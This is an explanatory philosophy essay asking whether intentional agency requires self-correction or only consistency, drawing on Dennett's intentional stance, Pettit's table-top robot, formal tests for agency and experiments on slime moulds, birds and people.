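# What makes a system an intentional agent rather than merely a consistent one

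## The question and the ideas it depends on

In the philosophy of mind and action, an intentional agent is a system that acts on its beliefs to bring about what it wants. For example, a woman is an agent in this sense when she walks to the café on the corner because she wants coffee and believes the café is open. Almost everyone agrees that adult humans are agents, but philosophers disagree about many other things that seem to behave sensibly, such as insects, dogs, thermostats, committees and language models. Ordinary speech is a poor guide because people use "want" and "believe" loosely. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of someone who watches a robotic vacuum cleaner and says that it wants to go to the kitchen.

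Part of the difficulty is that sensible behaviour can come about in very different ways. An engineer might build a warehouse robot with only one memory slot for each crate's location. When the camera registers a crate in a new bay, the new entry overwrites the old one, so the robot can never store both bay 3 and bay 5 as the location of crate 12. A woman, by contrast, might be sure for weeks that her passport is in the desk drawer and equally sure that it is in the coat she left at her sister's, because nothing leads her to consider the two beliefs together. Then, while packing for a trip, she notices that they conflict, asks herself which memory is more recent, and gives up the belief about the drawer.

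The robot and the woman both end up consistent, meaning that their beliefs do not conflict. The robot is rational by design, because its consistency comes from how somebody built it and not from anything it does to stay consistent. Evolution or training could have had the same effect. The woman noticed a fault in her own beliefs and changed one of them to fix it, which is self-correction. For several weeks she was less consistent than the robot, so if consistency were the measure of agency, the robot would count as more of an agent than her. Is the robot's kind of consistency enough for intentional agency, or must an agent be able to correct its own beliefs as the woman did?

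### Attitudes and direction of fit

Beliefs, desires and intentions are "propositional attitudes", or attitudes for short. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* starts with two examples, Galileo's belief that the earth moves and Pia's hope that it will rain. Each attitude is about something, as Galileo's belief is about the earth. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", and "intentional" in "intentional agent" has both this sense and the everyday sense of doing something on purpose.

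A person can have an attitude without thinking about it at the moment. Someone can want for months to propose to her partner but think about it only now and then. Some theorists also allow attitudes that never become conscious, but John Searle held that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. On the more permissive view, one can ask whether a wasp or a machine has beliefs without first settling whether it has experiences.

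Attitudes divide into two broad groups, according to what should change when an attitude and the world don't match. With beliefs, suspicions and expectations, the attitude should change. If the earth does not move, Galileo's belief that it does is false, and he ought to revise it. With desires, wishes and hopes, it is the world that would have to change, so Pia has made no mistake if she wants rain and the sky stays dry. This difference is called direction of fit, and its best-known illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the shopper's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude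 Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, describes the difference by how each man corrects his mistake. The detective changes his list, and the shopper changes what is in his basket.

It would be useful to have a test that distinguishes beliefs from desires in an animal or a machine. In 1994 Michael Smith tried to define the difference purely by what the two states do. Let *p* be any claim, such as "the road is dry". On Smith's account, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and dispose its holder to bring *p* about.

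Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's definition cannot work. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead but still believes just as firmly that the road is dry. The appearance would threaten her belief only if she took it to be accurate. But taking an appearance to be accurate is itself a belief, so the definition relies on the notion it is meant to explain. Smith's test also makes some desires look like beliefs. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, only while they are winning, and her wish that they do well disappears once they start losing.

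The charge of circularity matters if direction of fit is meant to define belief from scratch, but Humberstone, for one, did not read Smith as attempting that. Sobel and Copp themselves accept that different norms apply to belief and desire, so direction of fit remains a fair description of how the two usually differ. But it does not let us conclude that the heat-sensitive part of a thermostat is a belief just because it changes when the room does. When the driver discounts the misleading appearance of puddles, she seems to make a small judgement about her own evidence, though this may be no more than habit.

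### Three standards of rationality

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University and the Australian National University, judges an agent's attitudes and actions by three standards of rationality. People violate each of them in everyday life.

- Beliefs should fit the evidence. A man who has read the "closed" sign and tried the handle, and who still believes that the shop is open, breaches this standard.
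- Attitudes should fit one another. Someone who intends to spend the whole of Friday in Leeds and also the whole of Friday in Cardiff has intentions that do not.
- Actions should fit the attitudes. A commuter wants to catch the 8.10, believes that she must leave now to catch it, wants nothing else more, and stays on the sofa.

The last example depends on the words "wants nothing else more". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case, in which a thirsty person knows where the drinks are but does not get up. The likeliest explanation is that he has some stronger desire. Many apparent failures to act on one's attitudes can be explained this way. But an observer who may add desires without limit can make any behaviour look rational, so judging an agent rational or irrational requires some independent evidence of what the agent wants.

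An agent has to meet these standards because otherwise we could not use its beliefs and desires to explain or predict what it does. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, if you know that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard she will be at tonight's party, you predict that he will stay away. The prediction relies on all three standards: Jay's belief has to respond to what he heard, it has to fit with his other beliefs and desires, and he has to act on the result. But if Jay arrives, leaves, comes back, hides from somebody else and tells callers that Sally is abroad, and his behaviour on other evenings shows no pattern either, then neither the claim that he wants to avoid Sally nor any rival claim about what he wants explains what he does. His behaviour cannot be read as the pursuit of anything. Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for attributing beliefs and desires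 to a system and expecting it to act rationally on them, which works only if the system is rational to some degree.

That degree has no agreed value. Pettit says that in normal circumstances the system should reliably form beliefs and reliably act on them to fulfil its desires. The robot in his simple example, which tends objects on a table-top, can misjudge a position in odd lighting and still count as an agent, just as people do even though they fall short of all three standards every day.

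So the argument requires a system to meet the standards to some minimum degree, but not for any particular reason. The warehouse robot, with its single memory slots, meets the standard of consistency as easily as a person does. If self-correction is also required, that has to be shown by an argument that doesn't rest on the need for readable behaviour.

### Three kinds of correction

"It corrects its own errors" can describe three quite different achievements, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

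A thermostat set to 20 degrees corrects the world by switching the heating on when the room falls to 18. A deer that hears a rustle, takes it for wind, then looks again and bolts has corrected a belief about the world, assuming that deer have beliefs. Both are cases of error correction, which is a change in behaviour or belief because the world differed from what the system registered or aimed at. The woman with two beliefs about her passport did something different. She found the fault by comparing one belief with the other, without any new information about the passport.

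Anscombe's detective can correct either a belief about the world or his own thinking. If he looks into the man's basket, sees margarine and amends his record, he corrects a belief about the world. He corrects his own thinking when he strikes out entries because he knows that something is wrong with the record or with the way he made it. For example, he may find that his notes place the man at both the butcher's and the baker's at 10.15, or realise that he has been wearing his reading glasses all morning. He can notice either problem without looking into the basket again.

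A system corrects itself in the full sense only when it detects a fault in its own attitudes, evidence or reasoning and changes them in response. The warehouse robot does not do this, because its memory prevents conflicts from arising and nothing in it detects them.

There is still dispute about where correcting a belief ends and correcting oneself begins. Pettit draws the line at effort. In a 2025 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that animals update their beliefs all the time, but "subpersonally", through processes that run inside the animal and are not things the animal does. When a dog sees a rabbit, for example, a belief forms. Pettit uses "thinking" to mean an intentional effort to form a belief. His examples include trying to remember whose face one saw yesterday and squinting to make out an animal in the distance.

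But if screwing up one's eyes counts, an ape's deliberate second look seems to count too. O'Madagain (2026) makes roughly this objection in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, a review of Pettit's latest book. In an earlier study, O'Madagain and colleagues showed young children two pieces of perceptual evidence, one after the other, about the location of a marble. In some trials the second contradicted the first. Three-year-olds did not check and went with whatever they had seen last. They were significantly more likely to look for more evidence when the contradiction came from another child, who had seen different evidence and chose a different place. Great apes, by contrast, reliably looked again when their own two pieces of evidence conflicted, significantly more than the three-year-olds did, and largely ignored a partner who chose differently.

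The children's results fit Pettit's view that conversation and disagreement drew out the human capacity to judge whether evidence is good enough. O'Madagain thinks the apes' results undermine the further suggestion that a creature needs language to have that capacity. He claims only "at least precursors" in other species and leaves open how deep they run. That caution seems right, because a second look has two possible explanations. The ape may register that its evidence conflicts and check for that reason, which would be self-correction or something close to it. Or the conflict may just make the ape unsure, and being unsure may trigger a search, much as hunger does, without the ape judging its own evidence. Counting how often apes look again cannot by itself show which explanation is right.

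Fletcher and Carruthers (2012) argue in *Metacognition and reasoning* that people reason about their own reasoning using a "cobbled-together skill", a collection of self-management strategies they pick up from their own experience and their culture. If they are right, the woman with the passport may differ from the ape because of what she has learned to do, not because she has a special faculty that the ape lacks.

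### Two claims and five criteria

Self-correction could be important to agency in two ways. The strong claim is that it is necessary for intentional agency, so a system without it is not an agent, however smoothly it behaves. The more modest claim is that self-correction distinguishes one special kind of agent, the reasoner or the person, from the many agents that lack it.

The two claims conflict because if every agent could correct itself, self-correction could not set some agents apart from others. One clear case of an animal that acts on beliefs and desires but cannot correct its own thinking would refute the strong claim but not the modest one. Weakening the modest claim would require finding a creature that can correct itself but plainly does not reason, or one that reasons but cannot correct itself.

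The strong claim is more plausible than it may sound, because many theorists hold that aiming at truth is part of what belief is, so that nobody believes something unless she takes it to be true. On a demanding reading, this would require some concern with the standing of one's own attitudes before one could have any beliefs. On a weaker reading, something only has to regulate the state for truth, and a well-designed mechanism might do that.

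Pettit holds the modest claim. He reserves "reasoning" for the deliberate effort to get one's attitudes right, and he treats personhood as a further stage, at which creatures make commitments and can encourage or berate themselves over keeping them. He does not deny that animals are agents when he contrasts them with people on these points. He told Carroll that there is a sense of "think" in which animals certainly do think, and he credits them with beliefs throughout. O'Madagain questions which creatures can judge their evidence and whether they need language to do it. *Mind and Language* published Pettit's *Reply to commentators on When minds converse* in April 2026.

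Five criteria for intentional agency are in competition, and they do not sort the doubtful cases in the same way.

- Interpretability: a system is an agent if observers can reliably explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them.
- Inner organisation: the behaviour must also come from the right kind of internal states, connected in the right way, so that two systems could behave alike and only one of them be an agent.
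- Goal-directedness: the system must act for the sake of an outcome, so that, as Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, describes it, means and end can come apart and a creature whose first attempt fails can pursue the same end differently.
- Grasp of error: to have beliefs at all, a system must understand that what it believes could be false.
- Self-correction: the system must be able to find a fault in its own attitudes, evidence or reasoning and change them because of it.

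## A thermostat and a table-top robot

A thermostat is about the simplest thing to which a philosopher has seriously ascribed beliefs and desires. It can't detect errors in its own readings, so if it is an agent, agency doesn't require self-correction. The case for counting it as an agent rests on the intentional stance, which Daniel Dennett developed over two decades.

### The intentional stance

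In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. She could take the "physical stance" and trace the electrical currents through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. She could take the "design stance" and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed, but the best chess programs were already too complicated for this, even for the people who designed them. She can instead take the "intentional stance" by working out the best move, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the computer has, and expecting the computer to make it. People also use this stance to predict animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, they can predict that it will go to the cheese without knowing anything about mouse brains.

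Dennett (1981) describes the method in *True Believers*. The observer decides to treat the thing as rational and credits it with the beliefs it ought to have, mostly truths that matter to it and that it could have learned from its experience. She also credits it with the desires it ought to have, starting with basic ones such as survival and food. She then predicts that it will act on those desires given those beliefs. She begins by assuming that it is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate of its rationality as circumstances require.

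In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the chess computer really has beliefs. His definition required only that ascribing beliefs to it should help to explain and predict what it does, and anyone who disliked the word could call them "Intentional whatnots". By 1981 he made a stronger claim, that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

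This seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the particles up, without thinking about what anyone wanted. Humans would then seem to have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict the exact motion of his fingers on the phone. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. All of those movements are ways of ordering the shares, and the Martians can't see that from the physics alone.

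*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for whether such a pattern is real. Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, a much shorter message can describe the bars and list any stray dots. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description. With enough stray dots, the description is no shorter than the full list, and there is no pattern.

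He applies the test to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict the grid by calculating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method takes vastly less work, but it may fail if the program plays badly or stray cells break the machine.

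### What Dennett concludes about the thermostat

Dennett grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but points out that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its "belief" is about the boiler only because somebody connected it to one. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

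Dennett then imagines an engineer improving the thermostat. She adds a camera that can recognise shivering people, gives the device enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and lets it choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without rebuilding it, and so harder to interpret its internal states as being about anything except heating this room. Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which such a device begins to represent the world. In his view, people represent the world far more richly than the thermostat does, but the difference is one of degree.

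These improvements give the device senses, actions and some power of inference, but not self-correction. Dennett doesn't think people need self-correction to be believers either. He explains briefly that the stance works on people because evolution designed them to believe and want, by and large, what they ought to. He adds that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, we can't clearly tell from the stance what they believe, and there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. On this view, the woman who was sure that her passport was in two places is harder to interpret than the warehouse robot whose memory can't hold a contradiction.

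The case for the thermostat is weak because ascribing beliefs to it saves so little work. Anyone who knows that the switch closes below 20 degrees can already predict everything it does. Jonathan Bennett turned this into a requirement, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers exactly those episodes. In all of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism explains every occasion on which it turns on the heating.

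### Pettit's robot

Pettit describes a small robot that does more than a thermostat but is still very simple. It moves around a table-top on wheels, scanning the surface, and whenever it finds a cylinder lying on its side, it sets the cylinder upright. If someone knocks the cylinder down again somewhere else, the robot goes there and rights it.

The robot meets the standard of evidence because the position it registers changes with the cylinder's position. When someone moves the cylinder to the left, the reading changes and the robot turns left. Its sensor gives one output for each cylinder, so the robot stays consistent in the same way as the warehouse robot. It meets the standard of action because, when it registers a fallen cylinder, it makes the movements that will raise it.

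The robot's movements have to vary a good deal to produce the same result. In a later version of Pettit's example, the robot has to adjust to a bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, using wheels to move, some mechanism to grasp and levers to lift. A thermostat, by contrast, has a single reading and a single switch.

The robot also makes mistakes, such as when it knocks a cylinder at the very edge of the table to the floor. One reason to count this as a failure to right the cylinder, rather than as success at a second goal of clearing the table's edge, is that the robot makes no adjustments that would serve the second goal. It never pushes cylinders towards the edge, and it stands up those that lie a few inches further in. An experimenter could test this by fixing a low rail along the edge. A robot trying to get the cylinder off the table should lift it over the rail, whereas the rail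 should help a robot trying to stand the cylinder up, by keeping it from falling.

Pettit adds that the robot has to be reliable in circumstances that are normal "by independent criteria". Otherwise, an observer could blame every failure on abnormal circumstances, and any machine would count as reliable at anything. The observer has to say in advance what counts as normal, for example daylight and a cylinder at least ten centimetres from the edge.

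Pettit requires an agent to be reliable in what it believes and does, however that reliability comes about. The robot's reliability comes from its engineer, and the robot can do nothing to become more rational. If the lamp overhead makes it misjudge positions every evening, it will go on misjudging them until somebody replaces the lamp or the sensor. It can't doubt its own readings or reason in Pettit's sense. Pettit still calls it an agent, because he thinks simple agents are rational by design.

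If Pettit is right about the robot, the strong claim that agency requires self-correction is false. But someone who holds that claim will reply that the robot has no beliefs, only states that an observer finds convenient to describe as beliefs. To answer this objection, Pettit needs to show that the robot's success is more than a convenient way to interpret its movements.

### The triviality objection

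Dennett raised the difficulty himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this makes it an intentional system, Dennett says, then anything is one. He excludes it because we learn nothing new from the prediction. We already knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit.

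The same trick works in decision theory, where a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome and a rational agent acts so as to make the expected number as high as possible. Let *h*\* be the complete history of what a system did and what happened around it. Define its utility function *U* as follows:

- *U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*
- *U*(*h*) = 0 for every other history

The system maximised its utility whatever it did, because it achieved a utility of 1 and no behaviour could have achieved more. Where chance plays a part, we can instead assign a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one the system would take at that point, and 0 otherwise. As long as the system always does the same thing in the same situation, its expected utility is then 1, the highest possible.

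In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a common argument that very capable AI systems would pursue goals. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, minus the money. According to the argument, a very capable system would avoid such losses, so it would behave as if it were maximising some utility function, and would therefore pursue goals. Shah objected to the last step because a robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function, one that rewards exactly those twitches. So we can't infer from coherence alone whether a system has goals in the ordinary sense, unless we also restrict what its utility function may be about.

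Richard Ngo made a related point in 2019, arguing that what counts as coherent depends on whether preferences are over states of the world or over whole histories. If they are over whole histories, no behaviour is incoherent. Katja Grace replied to this line of criticism in 2021 that there is still some pressure towards goals, because a system that loses things it cares about through inconsistent choices has a reason to change. I think that's plausible, but it applies only to a system that already cares about something and can respond to such a reason, so we can't use it to decide whether the twitching robot or the lectern has goals.

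### Changed circumstances

Pettit's account suggests one reply, that the pattern of behaviour has to hold when circumstances change. If someone moves the cylinder, the robot goes to the cylinder's new position. When the lectern is carried into the corridor, it stays there and makes no effort to return to the centre of the civilised world, where it supposedly wants to be. Its behaviour no longer fits that desire, and an observer can still attribute a desire to it only by inventing a new one.

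This also rules out the utility function that rewards only *h*\*. If the cylinder had fallen somewhere else, the history would have differed from the start, every available action would have led to a utility of 0, and the function would not have helped us predict what the robot would do. But the second function, which rewards whatever the system would do at each point, still fits the system's behaviour in all circumstances, because its definition already contains that behaviour. Its flaw is that nobody can write it down without first knowing everything the system would do.

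### Simplicity and fit

That complaint can be made precise by measuring how long the competing descriptions are. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description states directly which output follows which input. An "agent" description gives a goal and derives the behaviour by working out what would best achieve it, allowing for occasional mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, this is

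P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

where *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same for the device descriptions. In the most general version, a description loses half its weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A utility function that contains the system's entire behaviour is extremely long for anything complicated, so it gets almost no weight.

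For the thermostat, the mechanical description "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case. The lectern's mechanical description, "it does nothing", is so short that adding a goal gains nothing. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is the opposite case. This network proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

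The team tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses its next move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations and roughly 10<sup>14</sup> possible rule tables. Described as an agent, it has the goal of reaching one particular balloon, so there are four possible goals. Some paths fit the device description better, and others fit the agent description better. A triangle that changed its goal halfway could still count as an agent if it didn't do so often.

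The result depends heavily on which descriptions the observer compares. Suppose the triangle is moving along a row towards the red balloon and continues for ten squares across open floor without reaching it. On the team's formulas, the device descriptions together give this path a probability of 1 in 286. The agent descriptions give it at least 1 in 44, so the odds favour an agent by at least 6.5 to 1. A marble could follow the same path, but the odds favour an agent because the observer allowed only four goals and happened to place one of them straight ahead.

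A more technical version of this worry arises if the device descriptions include every possible computer program, because one of them will be a program that plans towards goals. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed length to its description, which limits how strongly any amount of behaviour can favour "agent". Orseau and colleagues discuss penalising programs for running time as well as length. But then everything may look like an agent, because the agent descriptions are not penalised for the time their planning takes. To compensate, they suggest giving goals a lower weight. This is reasonable, but it means that the verdict depends partly on the choice of penalties and weights.

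Looking inside the system doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states can be mapped onto beliefs about hidden facts, so that the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires and the actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) This test requires much more than readable behaviour, but a system with one internal state and one output, such as the lectern, still passes if we suppose a world with one possible state and a goal that rewards that output. Millhouse (2021) offers a stricter version of Dennett's real patterns, on which a short program must be able to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. This excludes long and contrived interpretations,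 but the lectern's is very short. We can exclude the lectern by comparing that interpretation with a plain mechanical description, which does just as well.

### Actions with different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test for agency and an algorithm for finding agents from data. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. The lectern fails this test because it would stand still whatever the consequences. The twitching robot also fails if it would keep twitching regardless. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition under the name "functional agency", and acknowledges that the conditions for agency in AI research are generally much looser than those for human agency.

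The test is harder for machines to pass than it first appears. Suppose an electrician mistakenly wires a thermostat to an air conditioner. The room falls to 18 degrees, the thermostat sends its usual signal, and the room gets colder. The thermostat will keep sending the signal all night because it has no way to detect that the signal now has the opposite effect. Pettit's robot may do no better. If someone reverses its arm controls so that the command to lift pushes the arm down, a robot with a fixed program will repeatedly press the cylinder into the table. A robot that learned from the results of its movements would change its commands after a few failures.

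The replies lead to different conclusions about the same machine. The fixed robot passes Pettit's test, because it copes with cylinders in new positions, and it may also pass the simplicity test. It fails the causal test on its own but passes when considered together with the engineer, who would have programmed the arm differently if she had known what its commands would do. Even the robot that learns shows only error correction, since it changes its commands because the cylinder stayed down.

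### How much three cylinders can show

A simple calculation shows what this kind of evidence can establish. An observer doesn't know whether a machine is aiming at upright cylinders or running through a fixed routine of movements. She starts out sceptical, with odds of 1 to 100 for "agent". She places a cylinder in a position the machine hasn't encountered before and judges that it will right the cylinder with probability 0.9 if it is an agent and 0.1 if it follows a fixed routine. Each success therefore multiplies the odds by 9. After three successes they are

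(1/100) × 9 × 9 × 9 = 7.29 to 1

which is a probability of about 88 per cent.

If the second and third positions are so close to the first that a routine which managed the first would manage them as well as an agent would, succeeding from them adds no evidence of agency. The odds stay at 0.09 to 1, or about 8 per cent. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the observer had begun with even odds, as Orseau and colleagues do, successes from three sufficiently different positions would have taken her to 729 to 1. Her two hypotheses also don't cover every possibility, since "fixed routine" is only one of many ways to be something other than an agent.

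### The designer's goal and the robot's

Even a probability of 99 per cent would not show whose goal it is. The calculation supports the claim that the machine's behaviour is organised around getting cylinders upright, but the result would be the same whether the robot wanted them upright or the engineer did and was using the robot as her tool.

The robot's goal can differ from its designer's purpose. Suppose the engineer built the robot to stop bottles leaking. One day she lays an empty bottle on its side to dry, and the robot stands it up. It does the same when she lays the bottle down again. The goal "bottles upright" predicts this behaviour, but it isn't what she wanted. So the goal belongs to the robot, at least in the sense that it explains what the robot does when its designer's purpose does not.

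The origin of its goal can't by itself disqualify the robot as an intentional agent, though critics may object that somebody put the goal there. On Dennett's account, evolution put our basic desires in us too, and we still consider a hungry woman's desire for lunch her own.

A critic could instead say that a goal is a system's own only if something is at stake for the system, as when an animal will starve without food. The robot fails that condition, since nothing happens to it if every cylinder stays on its side. But a wasp would meet it, so the condition doesn't require self-correction. Or the critic could say that a goal is a system's own only if the system can question it and give it up. That does require something like self-correction, but it is very close to the strong claim, and she would need an argument for it that doesn't assume the robot isn't an agent.

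## A slime mould and a lookup table

Unlike the table-top robot, a slime mould can benefit or suffer harm from what it does. *Physarum polycephalum* is one enormous cell with millions of nuclei. It grows when it finds good food, and bright light damages it. It has no neurons, but biologists can offer it several foods, watch which one it moves towards, and test whether its choices are consistent. Defining intentional agency as consistent choice would count a consistent mould as an agent and exclude an inconsistent person.

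### What consistent choice means

Economists usually test for two properties. The first is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The second is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that a preference between A and B should not change because C has become available. For example, a diner who prefers soup to salad should not switch to salad because pie is also on the menu.

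Both properties follow if the chooser gives each option a fixed value and takes the one with the highest. If soup is worth 3, salad 2 and pie 1, the chooser prefers soup to salad, salad to pie, and therefore soup to pie. Adding pie to the menu doesn't change the values of soup and salad. This is why *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* describes such properties as necessary conditions for a scale of value that stays the same across contexts.

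No scale can rank the options of someone whose preferences run in a circle, and such a person can lose money as a result. Suppose a woman prefers a red mug to a blue one, the blue one to a green one, and the green one to the red one, and will pay 10p each time she swaps a mug for one she prefers. If she starts with the green mug and £5, she can swap it for the blue one, then the red one, then the green one again, which leaves her with the same mug and £4.70.

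1. A dealer offers her the blue mug for the green one and 10p. She accepts and has £4.90.
2. He offers her the red mug for the blue one and 10p. She accepts and has £4.80.
3. He offers her the green mug for the red one and 10p. She accepts and has £4.70.

She now has the mug she started with and 30p less. After ten rounds she will still have the green mug, but only £2.

She loses only if she meets a dealer who has all three mugs and she doesn't see what he is doing. If she notices that the swaps go in a circle, she might refuse the third one, and people do sometimes revise their preferences for that reason. No one trades with a mould in a dish, so it could have cyclic preferences all its life without losing anything in this way.

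### The oatmeal experiment

Humans and other animals often choose inconsistently. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) asked whether this comes from how brains process information or is a feature of biological decision-making in general. To find out, they studied slime moulds, which have no brain. They offered the moulds foods that differed in how much oatmeal they contained and in whether they lay in light or darkness. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, there were six options (three strengths of oatmeal, each lit or dark), and the experiment included both fed and starved moulds.

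Light makes the choice difficult because it damages the mould, which has to weigh that harm against a richer meal. *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015), a review by the same two biologists, describes another experiment in which moulds foraged in the light only when the food there was at least five times as concentrated as the food in the dark.

The moulds satisfied transitivity. Their preferences formed a single ranking from best to worst, with no cycles.

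The moulds did not satisfy independence. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that they chose equally often between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in bright light. Latty and Beekman then added a worse option, 1% oatmeal in the dark. The moulds showed little interest in it, but about 80% of them now went to the 3% food and about 20% to the 5% food, although neither food had changed. Scientific American implies that the starved moulds already favoured one of the two foods before the third arrived. In both accounts, though, adding an inferior food made the moulds choose one of the original foods much more often.

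The mould's inconsistency probably comes from how it moves. Each part of the cell contracts and relaxes rhythmically, pushing fluid back and forth. According to National Geographic, the contractions speed up where the mould touches food and slow down near something harmful, such as sunlight. A vein that reaches food carries more fluid and thickens at the expense of other veins, so a small early advantage can grow into a large one. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* connects the mould's inconsistency to this kind of feedback. The mechanics are still being studied, and *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025) examines them by confining moulds with blue light and following how they explore. But this account doesn't require the mould to represent foods at all, let alone compare them in thought.

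### Birds, people and worms

The evidence doesn't fit the idea that more sophisticated minds are more consistent, which would put people ahead of birds and birds ahead of slime moulds.

In one experiment, starlings chose among three feeding options that differed in how much the number of food pellets varied. Like the moulds, they showed no overall sign of intransitive preferences. But they preferred their favourite over their second choice more strongly when all three options were available than when only those two were. Unlike the moulds, the starlings showed no overall evidence of breaking the rule that adding an option should never increase an existing option's share of choices. The share of moulds choosing the 3% food rose from about half to 80% when an option was added.

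People can fail even the test that the moulds passed. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked Harvard students to choose between pairs of gambles. The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and the fifth offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with three more at equal steps in between. When the two gambles were neighbours, students tended to ignore the small difference in chances and take the larger prize. When they had to choose between the first and the fifth, the difference was too big to ignore, and they tended to take the better chance. So they preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the fifth to the first. The result shows that intelligent adults can have cyclic preferences, but not how common these are, because Tversky had selected the eight students from a group of 18 after a preliminary session suggested that they were prone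 to them.

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) report consistent choice in an animal with about 300 neurons in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization in chemosensory pathways* attributes the limits of the same worm's rationality to the circuits it uses to sense chemicals. Beekman and Latty list individual ants, along with humans, bees and birds, among the animals whose preferences shift when an inferior option appears. Whole colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a nest are in some situations immune to this effect, so a colony can apparently be more consistent than a single ant.

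These experiments used different tasks, so they can't rank species by overall consistency. But they do show that perfect consistency isn't necessary for agency, since Tversky's students were certainly agents. Some minimum may still be necessary, as Pettit holds. Consistency isn't sufficient either, since a robot that only twitches can be perfectly consistent without being an agent. Even the mould's better choices may need only a simple mechanism. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the mould, reports that it reliably chooses the better of two options that differ in one respect, but adds that simple movement towards or away from a stimulus would produce most of these choices.

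### Three meanings of "rational"

The mould may not be doing anything wrong, even if we call it irrational. In *Meanings of Rationality* (2006), the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik separated three uses of the word. Economists call a chooser rational if its choices are consistent, so that it behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. Biologists call an animal rational if its behaviour promotes its evolutionary fitness. Philosophers and psychologists generally mean that someone reached a belief or an action by appropriate reasoning, so the process matters to them as well as the result.

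*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal getting food at the highest possible rate can violate both transitivity and independence. The options in front of it may indicate what will be available soon, so even an inferior option can affect which choice is best. The best choice can also depend on whether a current option is about to disappear or a better one is about to return. The mould's shift towards the dark might have a similar benefit, though the oatmeal experiment doesn't test this. In *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) give a related example from work by Kacelnik and two colleagues, in which animals sensibly try out actions that bring in less energy in the short term. They agree with those researchers that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour.

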